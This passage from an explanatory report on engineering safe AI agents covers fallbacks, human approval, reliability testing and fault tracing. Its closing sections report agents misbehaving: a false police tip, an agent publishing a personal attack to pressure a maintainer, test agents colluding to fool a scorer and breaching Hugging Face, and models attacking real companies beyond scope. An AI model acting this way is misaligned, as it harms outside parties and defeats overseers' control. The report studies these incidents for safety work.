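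Delay also made the heaters harder to control. A decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters stayed on in the meantime, so the temperatures no longer matched the model's predictions, and it needed more attempts. The models also predicted temperatures poorly, which is a good reason to leave the simulation to a separate program. In one calculation, the forecast for 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high.

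Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, moved to two simulated plants. In the first, a mixing module with four tanks, the agent must choose a route and switch pumps and valves on or off. The second is a stirred-tank reactor, a vessel in which chemicals react while a jacket cools them, and the agent adjusts its setpoints. Each model had ten runs per fault.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
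|---|---|---|
| Mixing: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing: clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouling (loss of heat transfer) | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |
| Mean time per run, mixing | 33 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Mean time per run, reactor | 52 seconds | 43 seconds |

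The paper reports totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60 for the mixing module, but the module's five faults account for only 50 runs per model. The other ten runs probably had no fault. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of the 50 runs with faults.

Both models are now old and small, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. A simpler remedy for some of the mistakes would be a program that allows only the devices on the chosen route. With the weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini never left out a device it needed, but it often switched on the main pump as well.

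### How many attempts to allow

The handover is supposed to guarantee safety, but it is the step with the least evidence behind it. In the reactor tests, a deterministic fallback took over after more than five failed attempts. Vyas and colleagues counted these runs as failures even if the plant kept operating, and don't report how often the fallback kept it safe. The success rates therefore measure how often the agent avoided a handover. The 2025 experiments had no handover, although the design includes one. When the attempts ran out, the harness used the last path or the best available heater setting.

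A fixed number of attempts also ignores how fast the plant is getting worse. In one fouling run, the reactor's temperature had already passed its nominal safety threshold by the time the agent recovered it by reducing the inflow. The braking example suggests a better way to set the budget. Let T be the time until the plant becomes dangerous if nobody acts, b the time the fallback needs to work, and c the longest time that one attempt can take. The number of attempts N should then satisfy

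N ≤ (T − b) / c

If a reactor will overheat in 120 seconds, the fallback needs 40 seconds, and each attempt takes up to 25, the agent has time for three attempts. Five attempts could take 125 seconds, by which time the reactor would have overheated. The tutorial also recommends ending the loop early when the model keeps failing for the same reason. Ending early would have suited GPT-4o-mini with the stuck cooling valve, since no run that needed a second attempt succeeded.

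A more basic difficulty is that the digital twin can validate an action only against faults that somebody has already modelled, as Vyas and colleagues acknowledge. The tutorial's case for using a language model is that conventional methods have no prepared answer to unanticipated faults. But if a fault is new, the twin may approve a response that the real plant can't carry out. The method is most credible for faults that engineers can simulate but haven't written a recovery procedure for. There may still be many such faults.

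### What counts as safe for a software agent

A fallback also needs a safe state to bring the system to. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that its fallback could fly in a circle. Software agents are often like the aircraft, because customers and other programs keep changing the data after the agent stops.

Suppose an agent is moving an airline's bookings to a new database table with a different format, while the website continues to sell tickets.

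| Stage of the migration | If the agent simply stops | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent copies bookings to the new table, and the website uses the old one | The copy becomes outdated, but customers notice nothing | Stop |
| 2. The website writes to both tables and reads from the old one | Both tables stay current | Stay at this stage until someone decides |
| 3. The website uses only the new table | The old table falls further behind with each sale | Copy the new bookings back and return to the old table |
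| 4. The agent has deleted the old table | The website depends on the new table, even if it contains errors | Repair the new table |

Stage 2 is the migration's equivalent of flying in a circle, and it exists only because the designer included it. If the agent instead converted the original table row by row, an emergency stop halfway through would leave the bookings in two formats, and the website might be able to read only one of them.

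Stage 3 has a stopping distance, much like the car. Suppose customers make 100 bookings a minute, a script can copy 600 a minute back to the old table, and the airline can close the website for at most five minutes while the script runs. After t minutes, the return takes 100t/600 minutes, so it remains acceptable only if

100t / 600 ≤ 5, which means t ≤ 30

After half an hour, the old table still exists and nothing looks wrong, but switching back to it is no longer acceptable. A safety margin would shorten that period and leave less time to discover errors in the new table. The airline could instead keep writing to both tables for a day after the website starts reading from the new one. Each sale would take slightly longer, but the airline could still switch back during that day.

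The comparison with Simplex has limits, though. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) argues that language-model agents fail through deviations in reasoning and ignored protocols, and treats how to adapt system-safety methods to them as an open question. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for agents' changes to cloud infrastructure, and describes its assurance as probabilistic. In the migration, a program can count rows and minutes exactly, but it can't verify with certainty that "flexible" in the new fare column means what "refundable" meant in the old one. The fallback can return the website to the old table only after somebody notices the problem.

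### Human approval as a handover

When an agent asks for approval, it hands over a single decision and waits. The request is worth a person's time when a mistake would be serious and no program can reliably check for it. That covers irreversible actions such as deleting the old table, actions beyond the agent's authority, and judgements about meaning, such as whether the new fare column is right. A policy engine can decide most other requests.

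The passenger's confirmation is probably a better check than a clerk's. If the airline handles 1,000 flight changes a day and a clerk spends 30 seconds approving each cancellation, the clerk will read nearly identical requests for more than eight hours. The passenger makes only one such decision, knows which flight she wants, and bears the consequences.

People also take time to respond. Suppose an on-call engineer needs up to 15 minutes to answer and 5 to understand the problem. If the agent finds something wrong during stage 3 of the migration, it has to call her by minute 10 for her to decide by minute 30. If nobody has answered by minute 30, the harness should begin the return to the old table. Treating silence as approval would leave the riskiest decisions to the agent when nobody was available.

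### How frequent requests weaken attention

Coding agents offer the best evidence so far on how people handle approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. About two thirds of the developers were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets. Although 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, that knowledge wasn't associated with more careful approval. Developers in safety-critical work reported approving actions without close review more than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

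The survey relies on developers' own reports and can't show that frequent requests caused the inattention. As the paper notes, heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The survey still gives reason to doubt that warning people about the risks will make them read the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research on permissions and security warnings that showing people a prompt does not ensure that they understand it.

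Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve each action by default, and Anthropic has measured what they do. Users approve 93% of requests, according to *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier, gives more informative evidence of how users change with experience. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

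Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as trust building gradually, with users intervening when something needs correcting. That may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that edits files under version control, but it offers little protection against irreversible actions, because the user may see a deletion only after it has happened. Operators should keep approval compulsory for those few actions even if users turn it off for everything else.

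### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate. The operator then mainly watches a system that usually works and takes over when it doesn't.

People are poorly suited both to monitoring an automated system and to taking over from it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators also lose manual skills they seldom use, yet they need those skills most in an unusual emergency. And if a computer processes more information than a person can follow, the operator can't check its reasoning and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

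Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. That is longer than the half hour or so that Bainbridge says a person can keep watching closely when little happens. The typical stretch lasts only 45 seconds, so for most users the problem is probably repetition rather than long periods of watching.

Bainbridge also observed that plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who takes over from an agent may get only a command and two buttons. The harness should at least show which steps the agent has completed, which are pending, what will happen if nobody acts, and how long the person has to decide. Bainbridge suggested that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely take over. The airline's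 engineers could rehearse the return to the old table on a test database, which would also check that the script works.

### What Singapore and the European Union require

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organizations to limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help end users act responsibly. For accountability, it recommends defining checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's action, particularly when the action is high-stakes or irreversible. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. In the migration, deleting the old table would clearly call for such a checkpoint.

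The legal duties in Articles 14 and 15 of the European Union's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. An agent that changes flights or migrates a database would usually not be covered. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others.

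Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and migration.

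Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, so a Simplex-style fallback is an option but not a requirement. Providers must also protect the system against attempts to manipulate its behaviour.

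Neither article specifies how often a person should approve an action or how quickly a fallback must respond. Article 14 does require that the overseer can interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". For an agent that converts a database row by row, a button that only ended its process would not meet that standard. The provider would have to build in a safe state, like stage 2 of the migration, and make sure the agent could always return to it.

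## Testing where failures enter and which controls reach them

An operator has to run the whole agent many times, including with deliberately introduced faults, to learn how often it will finish its tasks. Engineers can show that a refund, a policy rule or a fallback works by itself, but small chances of error add up over many steps and one error can cause others.

### How errors add up over a long task

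If a task needs N steps and each one independently succeeds with probability p, the agent completes the task with probability pᴺ. At 99% per step, it completes half of 69-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. If checks repair 80% of the errors before the next step, only 0.2% of steps leave an error behind, and the agent completes 82% of 100-step tasks (0.998¹⁰⁰).

If a second check repairs 80% of the errors the first misses, the figure rises to 96%. But a check that reads the same information as the first will probably miss many of the same errors. If it repairs only 20% of the errors the first misses, the figure is 85%. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a second check on the errors that got past the first.

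Steps in an agent's task often depend on earlier ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, can stay in the agent's working state while the agent treats it as correct in later steps. The answer can then be wrong even though it is consistent with everything the agent has recorded.

Seeing its own mistakes can also make a model more likely to err. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models became less accurate on later turns when their records of earlier turns contained inserted errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but the Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not. The effect may therefore matter less for current reasoning models, although an uncorrected false belief can still mislead them.

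When steps depend on one another, an agent's chance of recovering from an error matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. At each step, an agent has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an existing error has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible failure. Without recovery, the agent has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without such a failure. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, its chance of getting through rises to about 60%.

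Researchers also disagree about how an agent's risk of failure changes as a task goes on. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a human would need. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would then complete a quarter of two-day tasks. On this model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organization METR, found them to be only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

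Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths can't establish whether the risk of failure changes during a task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step in half its tasks and a 10% chance in the other half. It completes 62.7% of 10-step tasks. Squaring that figure predicts 39.3% for 20-step tasks, but the agent completes 47.0%, and most of those are tasks with the 1% risk. The risk per step therefore appears to fall as the agent proceeds, even though it is constant within every task.

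Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. Zhao used such runs to reanalyse METR's data and found evidence against a falling risk for five frontier models. In a later release of the data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis also assumes that a short task resembles the beginning of a long one, which the data can't confirm. Until someone settles the question, an operator should test an agent on tasks as long as the ones it will handle.

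### Average success and success on every run

If an agent completes a task on 90% of independent runs, it has a 43% chance of completing it on all eight runs (0.9⁸). Researchers call the probability of succeeding on all k runs pass^k. Pass@k is the probability of succeeding at least once in k runs. With a 50% success rate, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the gap between pass@k and success on a single run reveals solutions that an agent can produce, but not consistently.

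Testers can estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes:

pass^k ≈ (c choose k) / (n choose k)

With seven successes in eight runs, 21 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 75%.

If an agent has an independent 90% chance of completing a case on each run, its chance of completing it on all eight runs (pass^8) is 43%. If it instead always completes 90 of 100 cases and always fails the other ten, its pass^8 is 90%. The airline could send those ten cases to staff, which it couldn't do if a different tenth failed each time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those the agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none.

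When agents repeated tasks from *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, some results were steady and others varied. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed all three. On another group, 11 of 13 agents didn't succeed on any task three times in a row. Results on this second group stayed poor when the agents tried again, so a harness that simply retried would probably gain little.

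Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task on the airline tasks of τ-bench and on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and other tools. If p is the agent's success rate on one task, they score its consistency as

(2p − 1)²

and average the scores over all tasks. An agent that succeeds on three of five runs scores only 0.04 on that task. One that succeeds on all five scores 1, but so does one that always fails, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate.

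Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across models dating from early 2024 to May 2026, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable next word where possible, so an agent with more random settings might vary even more.

They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Results on all 50 therefore need extra caution, including those for the verifier that Sah and colleagues tested. An airline that writes its own tests should check the expected results before blaming the agent for a failed test.

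### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails, but an engineer also needs to know where the failure began. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs from beginning to end. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a collection in which teams of agents try to answer questions, and seven from a mixed collection of other multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded:

- Origin: the step at which the fault entered, and its kind, such as a wrong decision or an invented fact.
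- Spread: the later steps that reused the resulting error, up to the visible failure.
- Evidence: anything earlier in the run that contradicted the error, and whether an agent used it.
- Detection and response: who noticed a problem, what happened next, and whether that removed the error.
- Controls: which checks could have observed the error and acted on it.

Such a record is more useful than a label for the final symptom. The team labeled 44 runs "incorrect verification", but those runs had five kinds of underlying fault. Some verifiers had accepted invented facts, while others had checked an answer to the wrong question, and these two problems need different fixes.

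Faults usually entered early. In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a median of another 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information, 26% were details that an agent made up, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped. The made-up details included placeholder arguments, such as a fake file path passed to a tool.

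In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 runs (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. In 41 of the 60, no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). The usual response was to replan or retry, but no response removed the error completely, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically kept the belief that had caused the error.

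These figures probably make agents look worse at correcting themselves than they are. The study contains only failed runs, so it leaves out every run in which an agent fixed an error and then succeeded. Agents also repaired some errors in the failed runs. In 11 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure later than the step human labellers had marked as decisive. The labelled step was usually a real error that the agents had since fixed, and a different fault caused the failure.

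### Crashes that the harness concealed

The study also found a type of failure its researchers weren't looking for. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator agent directs a web-surfing agent and other specialized agents. The model provider's content filter sometimes rejected a request from the orchestrator, which ended the run. The harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written.

A text search found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When (45%), and 25 of those ended with an invented answer. In 21 of those 25 runs, human labellers had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the web surfer. A developer who trusted the labels might have tried to improve the web surfer when the harness needed fixing. The harness should at least have reported that a provider error ended the run.

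### Which controls could have reached the faults

For each run, the record lists every control that could have both observed the error and reached the state the error affected, and marks the most direct one.

| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs in which it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Written goal and limits, fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
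| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded source for each stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Policy engine | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests of the result | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Enforced protocol between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Separation of instructions from untrusted data | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoint | 1 (1%) | 0 |

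A checkpoint appears only once in the table because it can't detect an error. Something else has to detect the fault and choose the right checkpoint to restore. Even then, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule.

The ranking depends heavily on the kind of task. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so policy engines had few harmful actions to block. They would matter far more for an agent that charges cards. Faults that data separation could reach were also rare, but that may not hold for an agent that reads hostile web pages.

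The 74% for independent judges is probably too high as a forecast, because a judge that could have read the evidence might still have misunderstood it. In TRAVERSE, a set of 2,518 annotated runs cited by Wang and colleagues, the best of six frontier models found the first mistake less than a third of the time. The 95-run study also has no successful runs for comparison, so it can't show how often a judge would interrupt an agent that was doing well.

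The method has other weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude annotated every run, and no human annotated a sample for comparison. Claude also read each run in full, which makes an ignored clue easier to recognize than it would be during the task. The team completed annotations for 96 of 203 available runs, working in batches instead of taking a random sample, and excluded one because its final answer was correct. It judged the controls without rerunning the agents with any of them in place.

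Some checks are reassuring. In 59% of the Who&When runs, Claude placed the failure's origin within one step of the decisive step labelled by humans, even though the two labels are defined slightly differently. The search for content-filter crashes didn't rely on Claude's judgement. It seems fairly credible that errors start early and persist despite contrary evidence, but the exact percentages for each control are much less certain.

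### Introducing faults on purpose

A tester can try the controls directly by introducing a known fault and watching what the agent does. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into 20% of tool calls, mostly timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections. Most models succeeded almost as often as they did without the faults.

That result is less impressive than it looks. In the published code, the test software itself makes up to three recovery attempts before it gives the agent an error. These succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, so all three fail 10.5% of the time. The agent therefore receives an error on only about 2% of its calls, and most of those errors are obvious.

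Plausible but wrong data is harder to handle. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a 2026 fault-injection study that Wang and colleagues cite, agents reported a problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an obvious error, but in only 59% when it returned a believable wrong value. An old fare is a believable wrong value because it looks exactly like a current one.

Rabanser and colleagues also changed the format of the tools' data, for example by renaming fields or switching from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock. Most models handled these changes well. Rewording the user's request caused more trouble, and how much varied considerably between models. The reworded requests included typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences, all of which an airline's customers will produce.

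*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) found a similar weakness in a smaller test with older models. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with the original requests. They succeeded in 141 when the requests could include irrelevant details or corrections. Gupta judged success by the final state of the database, so an agent could take a different route without penalty. The test had only 20 tasks, with two runs for each combination of settings.

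### An acceptance test for the airline agent

Suppose the airline is deciding whether its agent is ready for customers. It prepares 50 cases, including ordinary changes, full flights and requests the agent should decline. It runs them on a copy of its booking and payment systems and resets the copy before each run. A run ends correctly if it achieves safe success, or if the agent declines or hands over a case when it should.

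*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum thresholds before the runs begin and not combining the results into one score. In a combined score, good results on reworded requests could hide a double charge. The thresholds below are invented.

| Test | What the tester does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Runs each case eight times with the same request | At least 45 of the 50 cases end correctly on all eight runs, and no run breaks an invariant |
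| Reworded instructions | Runs each case with eight wordings, including typos and a correction halfway through | At least 45 cases end correctly with all eight wordings, and no run breaks an invariant |
| Injected tool errors | Makes searches time out, and loses the payment service's reply after it has charged the card | No passenger pays twice, and every run ends correctly or with a handover |
| Stale data | Supplies old search results that list a full flight as available or show an outdated fare | The agent never charges an outdated fare, and it asks the passenger before changing the flight or price |
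| Forced handover | Blocks the cancellation after the charge, then makes the model provider reject every request | Within one minute, a clerk receives an accurate list of completed and unfinished steps and can finish the case from it |

The criterion for repeated runs is strict, because an agent needs a success rate of about 98.7% per run to have a 90% chance of completing a case correctly on all eight runs. The airline should also spread the runs over several days. Zhao points out that runs launched together share infrastructure, which can make their results agree for reasons unrelated to the task.

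A person should check that each new wording still means the same thing. "An evening flight" and "a flight after six" could have different correct answers, and the agent shouldn't fail the test for treating them differently.

The tester should inject errors at the most dangerous moments rather than at random. If 2% of calls fail at random, only about eight of 400 runs would have a failed payment call. The tester can drop the payment reply in all 400 runs to check whether the harness looks up the charge before retrying.

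The forced handover test includes a provider failure because the harness may have to hand over when it can't call the model. A harness would fail this test if it relied on the model to write the summary. It would also fail if it reported to the passenger that her change was complete, much as the Magentic-One harness printed an answer after a crash.

If 400 independent runs contain no violation of the invariants, the airline can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 0.75%. At 1,000 flight changes a day, that still allows up to seven violations daily. The real uncertainty is larger, because eight runs of the same case are less informative than eight different cases.

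The airline can test the policy engine much more thoroughly by sending it forbidden calls without involving the model. It could generate thousands of charges with missing identity checks, wrong amounts or already-used confirmations, and check that the engine refuses every one. It should also send permitted charges, because an engine that refused everything would pass the test with forbidden ones.

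Any change to the model, prompt or tools can alter the results, so the airline should repeat the tests before releasing a new version. It also needs separate tests for prompt injection, because an agent that recovers from an outdated fare may still follow malicious instructions that appear next to it.

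## Is agent safety mainly a matter of system design?

Policy engines, checkpoints, fallback systems and acceptance tests are outside the model, and engineers can improve them without retraining it. Some researchers and security specialists conclude that agent safety is mainly a matter of system design. That could mean design is necessary, so no model is safe enough to run without limits around it. It could also mean design is sufficient, so good enough limits would make any model safe. Or it could mean design contributes more than the model does, in which case an airline with a spare month of engineering time should improve these controls before it looks for a better-behaved model. Proving that design is necessary wouldn't prove either of the other claims.

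### Safety as a property of the whole system

The case for treating safety as system design comes from accidents in which every part worked. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the leg sensors gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded. The software treated this signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. Both the legs and the software behaved as specified. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues from such accidents that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers, and that engineers can't establish it by testing each part separately.

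In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. Because reliable components aren't enough, designers should look for hazards at the level of the system. Operators' errors stem from their surroundings, so designers should plan for people who share control with the AI and will sometimes make mistakes. Systems also drift towards danger while in use, so operators need continuing feedback, such as audits. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) makes a similar case in response to the International AI Safety Report.

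Leveson's "system" is much wider than a harness. For the airline, it would include the managers who set the agent's targets and the team that chose the model. On that definition, a better-trained model is an improvement in system design, so hardly anyone could disagree that agent safety is mainly a matter of system design. Evidence can count against that claim only if "system design" means the software and procedures around a given model.

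Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a claim of this narrower kind in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They compare making an AI model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They argue that companies, researchers and policymakers wrongly treat safety as a property of models when they test models before release, try to make alignment less brittle, or look for a threshold of training compute above which models become risky. The airline task shows why this assumption can fail. A request for a passenger's departure time is routine if she makes it and dangerous if a stalker does. The two messages may be identical, so telling the two people apart depends on the login check rather than the model.

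Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. This seems right, and the argument is stronger for agents because they can do harm that nobody asked for, whereas the bad intention in misuse comes from a person.

Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* comes closest to claiming that design is sufficient. Snover argues that if engineers build a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", it doesn't matter in that deployment how intelligent the model is or what it is thinking. This is true, but it depends on the system being able to do almost nothing. If the two outputs were "refund" and "no refund", the model could still give the wrong answer every time, much as the DFKI planner could choose a bad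 action from its closed list.

Many security specialists interpreted the incidents of 2026 the same way. In SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure*, Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, advised, "Don't rely on intent, rely on controls," including isolation, least privilege, runtime enforcement and kill switches. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, argues that the incidents were mainly about containment and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome.

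### What limits leave to the model

Designers have to set limits before the situations that need them arise. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 work through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip claimed that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, but the page hadn't described a suspect. The missing rule is obvious now, but a ban on all forms would also prevent a web agent from booking a table or renewing a library card.

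Other harms depend on what a text means, which a program can't reliably judge. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent called MJ Rathbun that proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. An operator who lets an agent publish blog posts has no simple rule that would block this post and allow others.

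Unlike ordinary software, a capable agent pursuing a goal may look for a way around a refusal. If it searches for gaps, it could easily find one that a random mistake would reach only once in a million runs. How secure a limit is therefore depends partly on how strongly the agent's training rewarded it for finishing the task by any means.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*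 (2026).

Some tasks were impossible because of errors in the benchmark, and the agents that received them started looking for ways to cheat. A shared software service didn't keep the agents' activity separate, and about 1,200 of them used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Large groups worked on ways to fool the benchmark's automated scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR reports that agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was out of scope. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong post about the report.

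Within hours, the agents had a cheat that would have worked on any of their tasks. They didn't rely on it because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. If the agents had just submitted their answers, most would presumably have had no reason to attack anyone. A limit that existed only in the agents' beliefs seems to have led them to do something much worse. This is an extreme case of Ray's point that blocking an agent changes what it does next.

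This incident supports both sides. Stronger isolation would have kept the agents' cheating on a test from harming another company, but the weak isolation wouldn't have mattered if the agents had reported that their tasks were impossible. The incident is also evidence that design alone isn't enough, because the agents faced serious defences. *OpenAI shocked the world when its AI agents hacked another company* (Small, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask how an agent's motives arose from both its training and the conditions of its deployment.

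It's harder to tell how much the choice of model mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to an internal research model, which METR, using OpenAI's term, calls "highly persistent". Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. That would be strong evidence that the choice of model mattered if both models had worked on the same number of tasks, but without the number of runs for each, it can't show which was more likely to join. The investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it is much more informative about the agents than about the boundary.

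### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic found three incidents, which it disclosed on July 30, and later found a fourth from January. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the companies affected by the first three had noticed anything before the review.

All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its released products, but they had their usual safety training, as Anthropic noted in July.

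- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model gained access to a security company's database. It stated repeatedly that it was in a simulation.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that it belonged to the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target.
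- An internal research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It broke into one outside system and stopped when it realized its mistake.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that its target was no longer available and tried to abort the exercise eight times in all. It couldn't, and it broke into other companies' systems. A working way to stop might have prevented the whole incident.

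Anthropic at first described the incidents disclosed in July as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still interprets them this way and blames an environment that gave the model false information.

However, Anthropic withdrew its earlier interpretation in its alignment assessment of September 9. Its researchers had restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results without the preceding history were much more likely to recognize a real system.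 Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

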